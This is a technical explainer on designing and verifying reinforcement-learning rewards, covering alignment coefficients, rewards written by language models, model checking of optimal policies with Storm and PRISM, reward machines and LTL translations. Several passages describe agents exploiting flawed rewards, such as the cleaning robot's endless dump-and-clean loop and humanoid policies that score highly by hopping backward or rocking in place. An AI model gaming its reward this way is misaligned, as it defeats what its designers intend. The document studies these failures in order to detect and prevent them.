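Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns of 15 pairs of trajectories and which trajectory in each pair an expert preferred, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, though its size is very uncertain with so few people. Tuning was still slow with the coefficient, taking 44 adjustments on average compared with 50 without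 it.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two true rewards. The researchers gave Gemini 3 a description of the task and used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the reward it wrote with the true one on 500 trajectories.

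They also tried learning the reward from preferences over imagined trajectories. Two copies of the model, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then generates pairs of outcomes by choosing random totals for these features, with at most two differing within a pair. It picks pairs that plausible rewards rank differently, collects a preference between the outcomes in each pair, and fits a weight to each feature. The imagined outcomes need not be physically possible, and the method never runs the simulator.

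The table shows the average coefficient over three runs for five of the six true rewards. The model had a very detailed description of the objective in these runs. In the last column, a language model with the same description also chose between the imagined outcomes.

| What the true reward measures | Model writes the reward | Reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown: critical cases, strictness and rule changes | 0.58 | 0.71 |
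| Insulin: health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: treatment cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sixth reward added a political cost for tightening lockdown rules when infections are low. The learned reward did better there too but reached only 0.32.

The model wrote a simple reward perfectly but had trouble with rewards that trade off several aims, even when the description listed the trade-offs. More detail did not reliably help. On the health-focused insulin reward, the model scored 0.16 with no description of the objective, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with a very detailed one. Comparing imagined outcomes usually worked better. Rewards learned from 2,000 noisy preferences generated from the true reward scored 0.73 and 0.94 on lockdowns and 0.74 and 0.71 on insulin. No people took part,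 so it is unclear whether experts could judge imagined outcomes as consistently.

These scores measure agreement across many trajectories, so a reward can score well and still have the wrong optimum. Suppose a reward orders 500 trajectories exactly as a person would, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are wrong, so the coefficient is 0.992, yet an agent choosing among these trajectories to maximize the reward would pick the worst. A designer should therefore check which trajectories have the highest returns as well as the coefficient. The 500 trajectories also came from agents training on the true reward, so their training did not encourage them to exploit the rewards under test.

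### Trial and error and overfitting

Knox and his coauthors think it is reasonable to revise a reward after watching agents train on it in two cases: when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, and when the agent's behavior reveals something about the task that the designer had missed. Otherwise, the designer may overfit the reward, so that it works well with one learning algorithm but not others.

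After the 30 people in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted their rewards for the food-and-water grid, the researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one algorithm. One participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN, then submitted another that scored about 1,000. Counting all 15 cases as overfitting uses a generous definition, since a reward that does much worse with one algorithm might do better with the other two.

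The team's comparison of 107 rewards under four algorithms supports the same conclusion. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and only 0.25 for the sixth.

Designers can also overfit a reward to a particular environment. Of the 16 submitted rewards that had the wrong optimum in some layout, 11 had the right optimum when food and water were in adjacent corners.

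Language models can now run this trial-and-error loop themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write a reward, train a policy, examine the result and revise the reward. One of them, CARD, includes a version of the hand test. It keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and, before training on a new reward, checks whether that reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. This saves computation, but it can only catch faults that affect the stored trajectories.

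### Behavior missing from the list

A reward can pass every test in this section if the optimal behavior is missing from the list of trajectories. Suppose the cleaning robot can also wait, and dumping is free. "Clean, stop" returns 1, waiting one step first returns 0.9, waiting two steps returns 0.81, and never cleaning returns 0. A person who wants the room clean soon would rank these four trajectories the same way, so the coefficient is 1. But the optimal policy is to clean and dump forever, which returns 5.26. If the designer adds "clean, dump, clean, stop" and ranks it just above never cleaning, three of the ten pairs are wrong and the coefficient drops to 0.4.

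Collecting trajectories from varied agents helps. Muslimani and colleagues used agents partly trained on different rewards and found that the coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. However, partly trained agents may be too weak to find the worst exploits, as were the small networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, which merged normally.

The environment can be just as hard to anticipate. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers make sure a reward works in the situations they think of, but the same reward can cause bad behavior in new ones. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The road counted as easy by the usual rules of thumb, so a designer looking for difficult cases would probably have skipped it.

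Even established benchmarks have rewards with this problem. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

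A designer can test a reward function by inventing absurd ways to do the task and calculating the return each would earn. If any of them earns a high return, the reward function is faulty, and the designer has learned this without training an agent. Low returns for all of them rule out only those behaviors, and an automated search may still find a high-return behavior that nobody imagined.

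## Solving a small model and checking every optimal policy

If the environment is small enough to write down as a complete MDP, a designer can compute which policies are optimal and check them all with a model checker, including those that nobody would think to test by hand. A model checker explores every possible execution of a model and either confirms that all of them satisfy a specification or produces one that doesn't (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). A probabilistic model checker does this for MDPs and computes the probability that the specification holds.

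### The procedure

1. Write the environment as an MDP with a start state, and label the states with the propositions that the specification uses.
2. Compute the optimal action values Q∗(s, a).
3. In every state, delete each action whose value is below V∗(s), the value of the best action there.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker to find the lowest and highest probability of satisfying the specification among all policies that use only the remaining actions.

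If the lowest probability among the optimal policies is as high as the designer requires, every optimal policy meets the specification. If the highest probability reaches that level but the lowest does not, some optimal policies meet the specification and others do not.

The designer can find the highest probability that any policy can reach by running step 4 on the full model, before deleting anything. For example, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses a version of Frozen Lake, a common test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. No policy in this version reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822, so no reward can lead to a policy that does.

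Value iteration is the simplest way to compute the action values. It starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly replaces each Q(s, a) with the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best current estimate in the next state. The largest error shrinks by at least a factor of γ in each round. Making it a million times smaller therefore takes at most 132 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 1,375 rounds with γ = 0.99. A linear program gives the same values. It looks for the numbers V(s) with the smallest sum that satisfy

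V(s) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over s′

for every state s and action a.

### Why exactly the optimal policies remain

*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) gives a short proof that a deterministic policy is optimal from every state if and only if it uses only actions that survive step 3. Suppose a policy π uses only surviving actions. Its action in each state s is worth V∗(s), so V∗(s) equals the expected reward of that action plus γ times the expected V∗ of the next state. The policy's value function Vπ satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Vπ = V∗ and π is optimal. Conversely, if π is optimal from every state, then Vπ = V∗, so each of its actions is worth V∗(s) and survives.

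Policies that are random or have a memory need a slightly more general argument. Call V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) the shortfall of action a in state s. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The return that a policy π loses is the expected sum of its discounted shortfalls:

J(π∗) − J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ))], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This holds because Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected V∗(sₜ₊₁), so all the V∗ terms cancel except the one for the start state. No term in the sum is negative, so π matches the optimal expected return only if every action it ever takes is optimal.

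The formula also shows that an optimal policy can do anything in states it never reaches. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point and uses the term "uniformly optimal" for policies that are optimal from every starting point. Behavior in unreached states doesn't affect the check, because the probability of satisfying the specification depends only on states the policy can reach. But if the agent will sometimes start in other states, the designer has to repeat step 4 from each of them.

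### Why deletion is not enough without discounting

Some designers don't discount rewards (γ = 1). Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel and can wait without penalty. Waiting one step and then delivering still earns 10, so waiting and delivering have the same value and the designer keeps both actions. However, a robot that waits at every step never delivers and earns 0. The model checker would therefore report a minimum delivery probability of 0, even though every optimal policy delivers with probability 1. This problem doesn't arise with γ = 0.9, because waiting is then worth only 9 and the designer deletes it.

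Without discounting, an optimal policy still uses only surviving actions, as long as the optimal values are finite. A pass is therefore valid, but a failure may be a false alarm.

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in games of chance. The player's main goal is to reach a target with the highest possible probability, and the secondary goal is to avoid certain bad states, using only strategies that achieve the main goal. In one example, the player can move back and forth between two states forever. Each move back is optimal on its own, because the player can still go for the target later. Keeping only the optimal actions and then maximizing the secondary goal would give a strategy that loops forever. It would avoid the bad states with probability 1 but never reach the target. The correct probability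 of avoiding the bad states is 1/4.

They solve this by also requiring that the strategy reach, with probability 1, either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. In the parcel example, this rules out waiting forever. A designer who uses undiscounted rewards can add a similar condition, or instead check the reward with a discount factor slightly below 1.

### The cleaning robot with a penalty

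The cleaning robot's only choice is what to do in a clean room. Stopping is worth 0, and dumping rubbish is worth −c + 0.9 V∗(dirty room). The table applies the procedure to three penalties. It also includes the return of the endless loop, (1 − 0.9c)/0.19, for comparison with the intended policy's return of 1. The last two columns give the probability that the robot stops without ever dumping.

| Penalty c | Return of the loop | Value of dumping | Actions left in a clean room | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
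|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 2.11 | Dump | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | Dump, stop | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | −0.1 | Stop | 1 | 1 |

At c = 0.9, stopping and dumping tie, so some optimal policies meet the specification but others don't. A designer who checked only the policy that an ordinary solver returned could see either behavior, depending on how the solver breaks ties.

The result also depends on the discount factor. If the robot will stop after the next cleaning, dumping once more gives a reward of −c now and 1 on the next step, for a discounted value of −c + γ. Stopping is the only optimal choice when c is greater than γ. A penalty of 0.95 passes at γ = 0.9 but fails at γ = 0.99, where the loop has a return of 2.99. A penalty of 1 passes for every discount factor below 1.

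*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) describes how, for any finite MDP, a finite number of points divide the possible discount factors into intervals. The set of optimal deterministic policies stays the same within each interval and changes from one interval to the next. The optimal values change continuously, so a tiny increase in γ can switch the optimal behavior from stopping to looping while barely changing those values. Anyone who changes the discount factor during training should run the check again.

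### PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are established programs for probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Storm with the children's board game First Orchard. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps away. Each turn, a player rolls a die. Four sides each show a type of fruit, and the player picks one piece of that type. The fifth side lets the player pick any fruit, and the sixth moves the raven one step closer. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives.

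A user can describe a model in the PRISM language, which both programs read, or in Python. In Python, the user writes short functions that return the actions available in a state, the possible next states with their probabilities, the labels and the rewards. The software starts from the initial state and follows every action until it finds no new states.

The user then writes queries. For example, `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]` gives the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a state labeled "PlayersWon", which is 0.6314 for First Orchard. Replacing `Pmax` with `Pmin` gives the lowest. Similar queries about rewards show that a game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose.

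Storm attaches labels to states, not actions, so the ban on dumping needs an extra variable that records whether the robot has dumped rubbish. This doubles the model from three states to six. A designer can then run `Pmin` and `Pmax` on the specification "eventually reach the final state without having dumped". For more complicated LTL formulas, the model checker translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finite memory that follows the trajectory, and combines it with the model.

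Rewards in the tutorial are never negative, and its queries add them up without discounting. A designer with penalties and a discount factor can instead carry out steps 2 and 3 in separate code and pass only the remaining actions to Storm, since step 4 does not use the rewards.

Storm also supports multi-objective queries, which optimize one quantity while keeping another above a threshold. For example, Volk and coauthors compute the highest expected number of rounds among policies that win at least 60% of the time. A designer could use this kind of query to find the lowest probability of meeting the specification among near-optimal policies, but only for undiscounted rewards.

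Storm can also return a policy that attains the probability it computed. If the lowest probability in step 4 is too low, this policy is an example of optimal behavior that breaks the specification, and a designer can study it to see what is wrong with the reward. The designer can then fix a policy in the model and compute other probabilities for it. For example, a policy that Storm found for winning First Orchard picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, while the best policy for picking cherries does so with probability 0.91.

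Large policies are hard to read as lists of states and actions. For First Orchard, an automatically generated decision tree summarizing the policy had 15 layers. Volk and colleagues found a much simpler policy after letting a search tool describe states by whether each type of fruit has the most pieces left, which was to pick whichever fruit is most plentiful.

### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. A version of First Orchard with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. The full game has 22,469. With ten trees and a correspondingly larger die, the same rules would give about 645 million. If the specification depends on facts about earlier steps, the state must record those too, and each one multiplies the number again.

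Storm can reduce the problem in two ways. A decision diagram stores repeated structure once, and represents the 44,954 transitions of the full game with 946 nodes. Bisimulation merges states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the states in First Orchard. Much of this saving is possible because the four trees are interchangeable. A designer who merges states before computing action values has to make sure the merged states also have the same rewards and labels.

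These methods depend on regular structure, which many environments lack. If the state includes continuous quantities, such as a robot's joint angles, the designer has to round them to a finite grid before building the model. The check then applies only to the rounded model, and a finer grid quickly becomes too large.

### Uncertain probabilities

Designers rarely know the transition probabilities exactly. An interval MDP allows for this by giving each probability a range. Volk's team replaced the 1/6 probability of each side of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best policy wins with probability 0.4315 if the probabilities within this range are as bad as possible for the players, and 0.7961 if they are as good as possible.

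Using intervals for the transition probabilities only in step 4 can hide a faulty reward, because those probabilities also determine which actions are optimal. Suppose the penalty for dumping is 0.8 and an attempt to dump sometimes fails and leaves the room clean. If the attempt succeeds with probability x, dumping once and then stopping after the next cleaning is worth −0.8 + 0.9x. A designer who estimates x as 0.85 gets a value of −0.035, deletes dumping and concludes that the reward passes. If the true probability is 0.95, the value is 0.055 and the optimal policy is to dump forever. Giving x a range from 0.85 to 0.95 in step 4 would not reveal this, because the designer has already deleted dumping.

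A safer method is to compute the highest possible value of each action and the lowest possible value of each state, given the ranges. The designer then deletes an action only if its highest value is below its state's lowest value. This keeps every action that could be optimal, so a pass holds for all probabilities in the ranges. However, it may also keep actions that are never optimal and cause a false alarm.

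### Errors in the model, the labels and the arithmetic

A reward that passes in the model may still fail in the real environment, which may contain things the model leaves out. If the cleaning robot's designer left out the dumping action, every reward for cleaning would pass. The model must also include the rules that end an episode. For example, if each training episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the state must include the number of steps left. A model learned from data can be wrong in other ways too, especially where data are scarce.

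Even if the model is correct, a wrong label can make the check pass when it should fail. Suppose the designer attaches the label "stopped" to the clean room instead of the final state. The robot always cleans the room on its first step, so even the policy that loops forever would reach a state labeled "stopped" with probability 1.

A simple test is to compute the lowest and highest probabilities on the full model, before deleting any actions. For the cleaning robot, they should be 0 and 1, because the robot can dump forever or stop. If the label is wrong or the dumping action is missing, the lowest probability is already 1. The specification then holds whatever the robot does, so a pass would not be evidence about the reward. Volk and colleagues also recommend simulating and drawing a model before checking it.

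Numerical errors matter most when actions tie or nearly tie. At c = 0.9, dumping and stopping are both worth exactly 0. If rounding made dumping seem worth −0.000001, a program that kept only the best action would discard dumping, and the faulty reward would pass the check.

The designer can prevent this with a tolerance. If every computed action value is within δ of the true one, keeping all actions whose computed values are within 2δ of the best keeps every optimal action. It also removes any action whose true value is more than 4δ below the best. Any suboptimal actions that remain may cause a false alarm but never a false pass. When value iteration starts from zero, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest absolute reward, so the designer can make δ as small as needed by choosing k. For a small model, solving the equations with exact fractions avoids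 this error.

It is unsafe to stop value iteration just because the policy has not changed for a while. In an example from *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013), an agent chooses between a single reward now and a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, the endless rewards are worth 9. If the single reward is 8.999, value iteration starting from zero selects it for the first 87 rounds and only then switches to the correct action. Raising the single reward closer to 9 can make the delay arbitrarily long.

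The model checker's precision setting can also change the result. Storm's default is 10⁻⁶. When Volk's team loosened it to 0.1, the computed probability of winning First Orchard fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815. A user checking whether the probability was at least 0.6 would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't.

### Checking one trained policy

The tool COOL-MC connects trained policies to Storm. It begins in the start state, queries the policy for its action, adds the possible next states, and repeats this for every state the policy can reach. The result is a Markov chain, an MDP with no choices left. Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the specification.

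Unlike the four-step procedure, COOL-MC checks only one policy. The Q-learning robot that never tried dumping would pass with a probability of 1, even though the only optimal policy when c = 0 is to dump forever. But COOL-MC can find failures that come from training, which a check of optimal policies does not cover.

Many trained policies sample their actions from probabilities set by a neural network. An earlier version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability. In a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, the old method gave a collision probability of 0, while the policy's real collision probability was 1. Including every action increased the size of the Markov chain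 from 8,192 to 40,960 states and the checking time from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

Gross later used COOL-MC to check small neural networks whose weights language models had written directly. In all 18 runs across three environments, the network achieved the highest possible probability of completing its task. However, model checking found failures when he changed the task or the requirement. Six of the networks controlled a taxi in a task that ended after two jobs. All six always completed both jobs, but when the episode continued, two of them never completed a third.

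Gross also required the taxi never to carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1. A language model then edited the network to choose optimal actions in more states. The share of states where it did so rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the edited network met the requirement with probability 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network. One mistake in a state that a policy always visits can make it fail, so counting how often it chooses an optimal action is a poor substitute for computing what happens when it runs. The largest model in these experiments had 16,496 states.

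### Statistical model checking

When an environment is too large for an exact model but a simulator exists, statistical model checking can estimate how often a policy fails by running it in many random scenarios. The result is an upper bound ε on the probability of failure, with confidence 1 − δ. If N independent runs contain no failure, this result is justified as long as (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. For δ = ε = 1%, this takes 459 runs, regardless of how many states the environment has.

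In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) applied this method to 25 published policies for four simulated robots, including a humanoid. They tested whether each policy avoided unsafe states such as falling over, with δ and ε both set to 1%. Only six passed, and all four humanoid policies failed. The rewards for these robots include a bonus for staying in a safe state, but the test does not show whether the failures come from the rewards or from incomplete training.

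The team also built a method that trains a policy, searches for failures by random simulation, adds the failed scenarios to the training set and repeats until the policy passes. Safety is a strict requirement in this method instead of a bonus in the reward. The resulting humanoid policy passed at the same 1% levels, with a return of at least 12,240. Training took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on one. Standard methods need roughly 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

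Statistical model checking needs a particular policy to run, so unlike the exact check, it cannot examine every optimal policy. It can also miss rare failures. A policy that causes a disaster in one run in 10,000 would pass a test of 459 runs about 95% of the time.

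## Building the reward from a logical specification

Model checking tests a reward that someone has already written. A designer can instead build the reward from the specification, using a method proven to produce the right optimal policies. The proof covers every environment that satisfies its assumptions, so the designer does not have to solve a new model for each task. However, many specifications depend on what happened earlier, so the reward usually needs memory.

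### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events and determines the reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it as a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ). U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states. At each step, a labelling function lists the propositions that are true, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". δᵤ takes this list and the current machine state and gives the next machine state. δᵣ gives the reward function for the current machine state.

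In one of their examples, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Agent reaches the coffee machine | 0 | Has coffee |
| Has coffee | Agent reaches the office | 1 | Finished |
| Either | Agent steps on a decoration | 0 | Finished |

If the environment's state records only the agent's position, a Markov reward can't express this task, because the agent would get the same reward for arriving with coffee as without it.

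The product of a machine and an MDP is again an ordinary MDP, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent acts, s changes with the usual probabilities and u changes according to δᵤ. The reward now depends only on the current step in the product, and every policy has the same expected return as before. A designer can therefore compute action values and run a model checker on the product as on any other MDP. The agent has to observe u as well as s.

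A reward machine has a fixed number of states, which limits how much history it can store. For example, it can distinguish between zero, one and several visits to a petrol station, but it can't count visits without limit.

### Three rewards for the cleaning robot

The cleaning robot's original reward gave +1 for every cleaning, which made the endless loop optimal when dumping was free. A machine that gives +1 for the first cleaning only doesn't fully fix this, because the loop then returns 1, the same as cleaning once and stopping. After the first cleaning, stopping and dumping are both worth 0, so some optimal policies stop and others dump rubbish forever.

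The designer can fix this with a reward that needs no memory, giving +1 when the robot stops in a clean room and nothing for cleaning. In the clean room, stopping immediately is worth 1. Dumping, cleaning again and then stopping earns the same reward two steps later, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Stopping immediately is strictly better for every discount factor below 1.

Adding memory makes the reward stricter. A machine with the states "never dumped" and "dumped" can reward stopping only in the "never dumped" state, which makes dumping worth 0. The table compares the three rewards. Its last column shows how large p can be if a robot that dumps with probability p each time the room is clean is still to be near-optimal.

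| Reward of 1 for | Value of stopping | Value of dumping | Largest p within 0.05 of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cleaning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stopping in a clean room | 1 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Stopping without ever having dumped | 1 | 0 | 0.056 |

With the last reward, the expected return is 0.9(1 − p), which is 0.9 times the probability that the robot meets the specification, so maximizing the return also maximizes that probability. This relationship holds because the robot always stops on its second step when it succeeds. In most tasks, success can take any amount of time, and discounting can then break this relationship.

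### What a translation has to guarantee

Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable method that constructs a reward from the states, actions, labels and specification. Every policy that is optimal for this reward must also maximize the probability of meeting the specification, whatever the transition probabilities are. This applies the "every optimal policy" criterion to all transition probabilities at once.

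The translation must not use the transition probabilities, because a learning agent usually has to act in an environment where nobody knows them. If the designer does know them and the model is small enough, a model checker can compute the best policy directly from the formula, and no reward is needed.

### Why discounted rewards fail

Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel and earns a reward of 1 on delivery. It can keep trying a slow method that succeeds with probability x at each step, or it can gamble once, delivering immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise losing the parcel. The specification favors the slow method for every x above zero, because repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 1. With discount factor γ, the expected return is x/(1 − γ(1 − x)) for the slow method and 0.5 for the gamble.

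| Discount factor γ | Chance x per step | Return of the slow method | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | Slow method |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.34 | Gamble |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.84 | Slow method |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.33 | Gamble |

Raising γ helps for a given x, but for every γ below 1 there is a smaller x that makes the gamble optimal again.

A cleverer reward can't avoid this problem. Alur and coauthors prove that no optimality-preserving translation to discounted rewards exists even for specifications as simple as "eventually reach b". Their proof uses an agent that chooses once between two actions:

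1. Suppose action 1 always reaches the goal, while action 2 leads to a waiting state that the agent never leaves. A correct reward must give action 1 a higher return, by some margin.
2. Now let action 1 fail very rarely, and give the agent a tiny chance at each step of moving from the waiting state to the goal. Action 2 now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the better choice.
3. If the chance of leaving is small enough, the agent waits so long that discounting removes almost all the value of what happens afterwards. The returns barely change, and action 1 still has the higher one.

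The argument also works for rewards with unlimited memory, and a similar one covers safety specifications such as "always avoid a".

Some methods turn LTL formulas into discounted rewards with the right optimum, provided γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities. In the parcel example, γ = 0.99 is enough only if x is above about 0.0099. The translation alone therefore doesn't guarantee the right optimum, but a designer with a rough model can choose γ, build the product and check the optimal policies with a model checker.

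### Average reward and the petrol station

An alternative is to maximize the long-run average reward per step:

J_avg(π) = lim inf E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t] as t → ∞

The lower limit (lim inf) covers cases where the average never converges. Delays no longer matter, because no finite number of steps affects the average. For "eventually deliver", a machine can give a reward of 0 on every step before delivery and 1 on every step afterwards. A trajectory then averages 1 if the robot ever delivers and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of delivering. The slow method scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5, whatever x is. For a safety specification, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

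Some tasks need a reward with memory even when the agent maximizes average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose a Markov reward R made every optimal policy do this. A car that visits once and then stays at home forever has an average reward of R(stay), because the trip takes only a few steps. A car that never leaves home has the same average. If the first car is optimal, so is the second, even though it never visits the station. The proof holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

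A reward machine with three states (no visits, one visit, and more than one visit) solves the problem. It gives a reward of 1 on every step in the "one visit" state and 0 on every other step. The highest possible average reward is 1, and a car achieves it by visiting exactly once.

### A translation for every LTL formula

Alur and coauthors left open whether reward machines with average reward could handle every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that they can. As in model checking, the construction first turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the trajectories that satisfy the formula. The paper's automaton accepts a trajectory if the trajectory takes it through certain states infinitely often and through certain others only finitely often.

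The product of this automaton and the MDP has some regions where the agent can stay forever and travel between any two states. Such a region is accepting if it contains a state that the agent must visit infinitely often and none that it must eventually stop visiting. With probability 1, a trajectory satisfies the formula only if it eventually enters an accepting region and stays there.

Giving an agent a reward of 1 on every step inside an accepting region can encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose the agent can wait in state X or walk to state Y and back, and the specification requires it to visit Y infinitely often. X and Y together form an accepting region, so an agent that waits in X forever receives a reward of 1 on every step without ever visiting Y.

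The paper solves this by choosing one action for each state in the region, so that an agent that always takes these actions keeps visiting every state in a smaller accepting region. In the example, the chosen action in X is to walk to Y. The machine gives a reward of 1 while the agent follows the chosen actions, and 0 forever once the agent departs from them. An agent that waits in X once and then visits Y regularly also meets the specification, but it gets no reward after that wait. This does no harm, because acceptable policies can be suboptimal as long as every optimal policy is acceptable.

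The machine therefore has to read the environment's states and actions. Alur and coauthors prove that a machine that reads only the labels can't express "b is true infinitely often" for every environment. One agent might make b true once every million steps, while another has a small chance of failing at the start but otherwise makes b true at every step. Only the first agent is certain to satisfy the formula, but a machine that reads only labels can't always give it the higher average reward.

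The translation also covers near-optimal policies. A policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and the two have the same maximum. If the average reward of π is within ε of the maximum, then

Pr(π satisfies φ) ≥ J_avg(π) ≥ max J_avg − ε = max Pr − ε

so its probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible too.

This construction requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The machine is then about as large as the automaton. Without that knowledge, the machine has to record every transition the agent has seen and recompute the accepting regions as new transitions appear, which makes its size exponential. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can observe the full state.

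### Why learning is guaranteed only in the limit

Even with a correct reward, an agent may need an unpredictable amount of experience to find a good policy. Some algorithms for discounted rewards have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With high probability, the number of times such an algorithm outputs a policy that is not near-optimal stays below a bound that depends only on the size of the task and the required accuracy and confidence. Alur and coauthors prove that no algorithm can have this guarantee for safety specifications.

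In their proof, an agent can stay in its starting state or move permanently to another. One of the two states is completely safe, and in the other each step has probability δ of an accident. The probability of never having an accident is 1 if the agent stays in the safe state and 0 if it stays in the dangerous one, where an accident eventually happens. The agent can't tell the states apart until it has an accident. If δ is one in a million, it has about a 90% chance of spending 100,000 steps in the dangerous state without one. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no number of steps chosen in advance is always enough to tell the states apart.

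Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because accidents in the distant future hardly affect the return, so choosing the dangerous state lowers the return only slightly when δ is tiny. But discounted rewards also can't express the specification, because they give the distant future so little weight.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that eventually finds an optimal policy. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, aiming for an error of at most 1/k and allowing a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onward, every successful round produces a policy that is optimal for the average reward. But nobody can tell when that round has arrived, so an engineer who stops training after a fixed time needs separate evidence about the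 resulting policy.

### Using the value function as a certificate

For a small finite model, a model checker can provide that evidence. For a model with infinitely many states, researchers can prove that a policy meets a specification by finding a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected value falls, or at least does not rise, as the policy runs. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a suitable reward, the value function of a successful policy provides such a certificate.

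Their method turns the formula into an automaton with pairs of sets (A, B). For each pair, a trajectory that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. A certificate for one pair is a function W(s) ≥ 0, defined on a set of states that the policy never leaves, with two properties:

- In states in A but not in B, the expected next value of W is at most W(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.
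- In states in neither set, the expected next value of W is at most W(s).

In B, W may rise by any amount. Each visit to A outside B lowers W by at least ε on average, and W can't fall below zero. So the policy can't keep visiting A forever unless it also keeps returning to B.

For "the cleaning robot eventually stops", A contains every state and B contains only the final state. The designer pays 1 on every step in the final state and sets W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − Vπ(s). With γ = 0.9, the policy that cleans once and stops gives these values:

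| State | Vπ | W |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty room | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Clean room | 9 | 1 |
| Final state | 10 | 0 |

W falls by at least 0.9 on each step until the robot stops, which proves that it stops. For the endless loop, Vπ is 0 in both rooms, so W stays at 10 and the proof fails.

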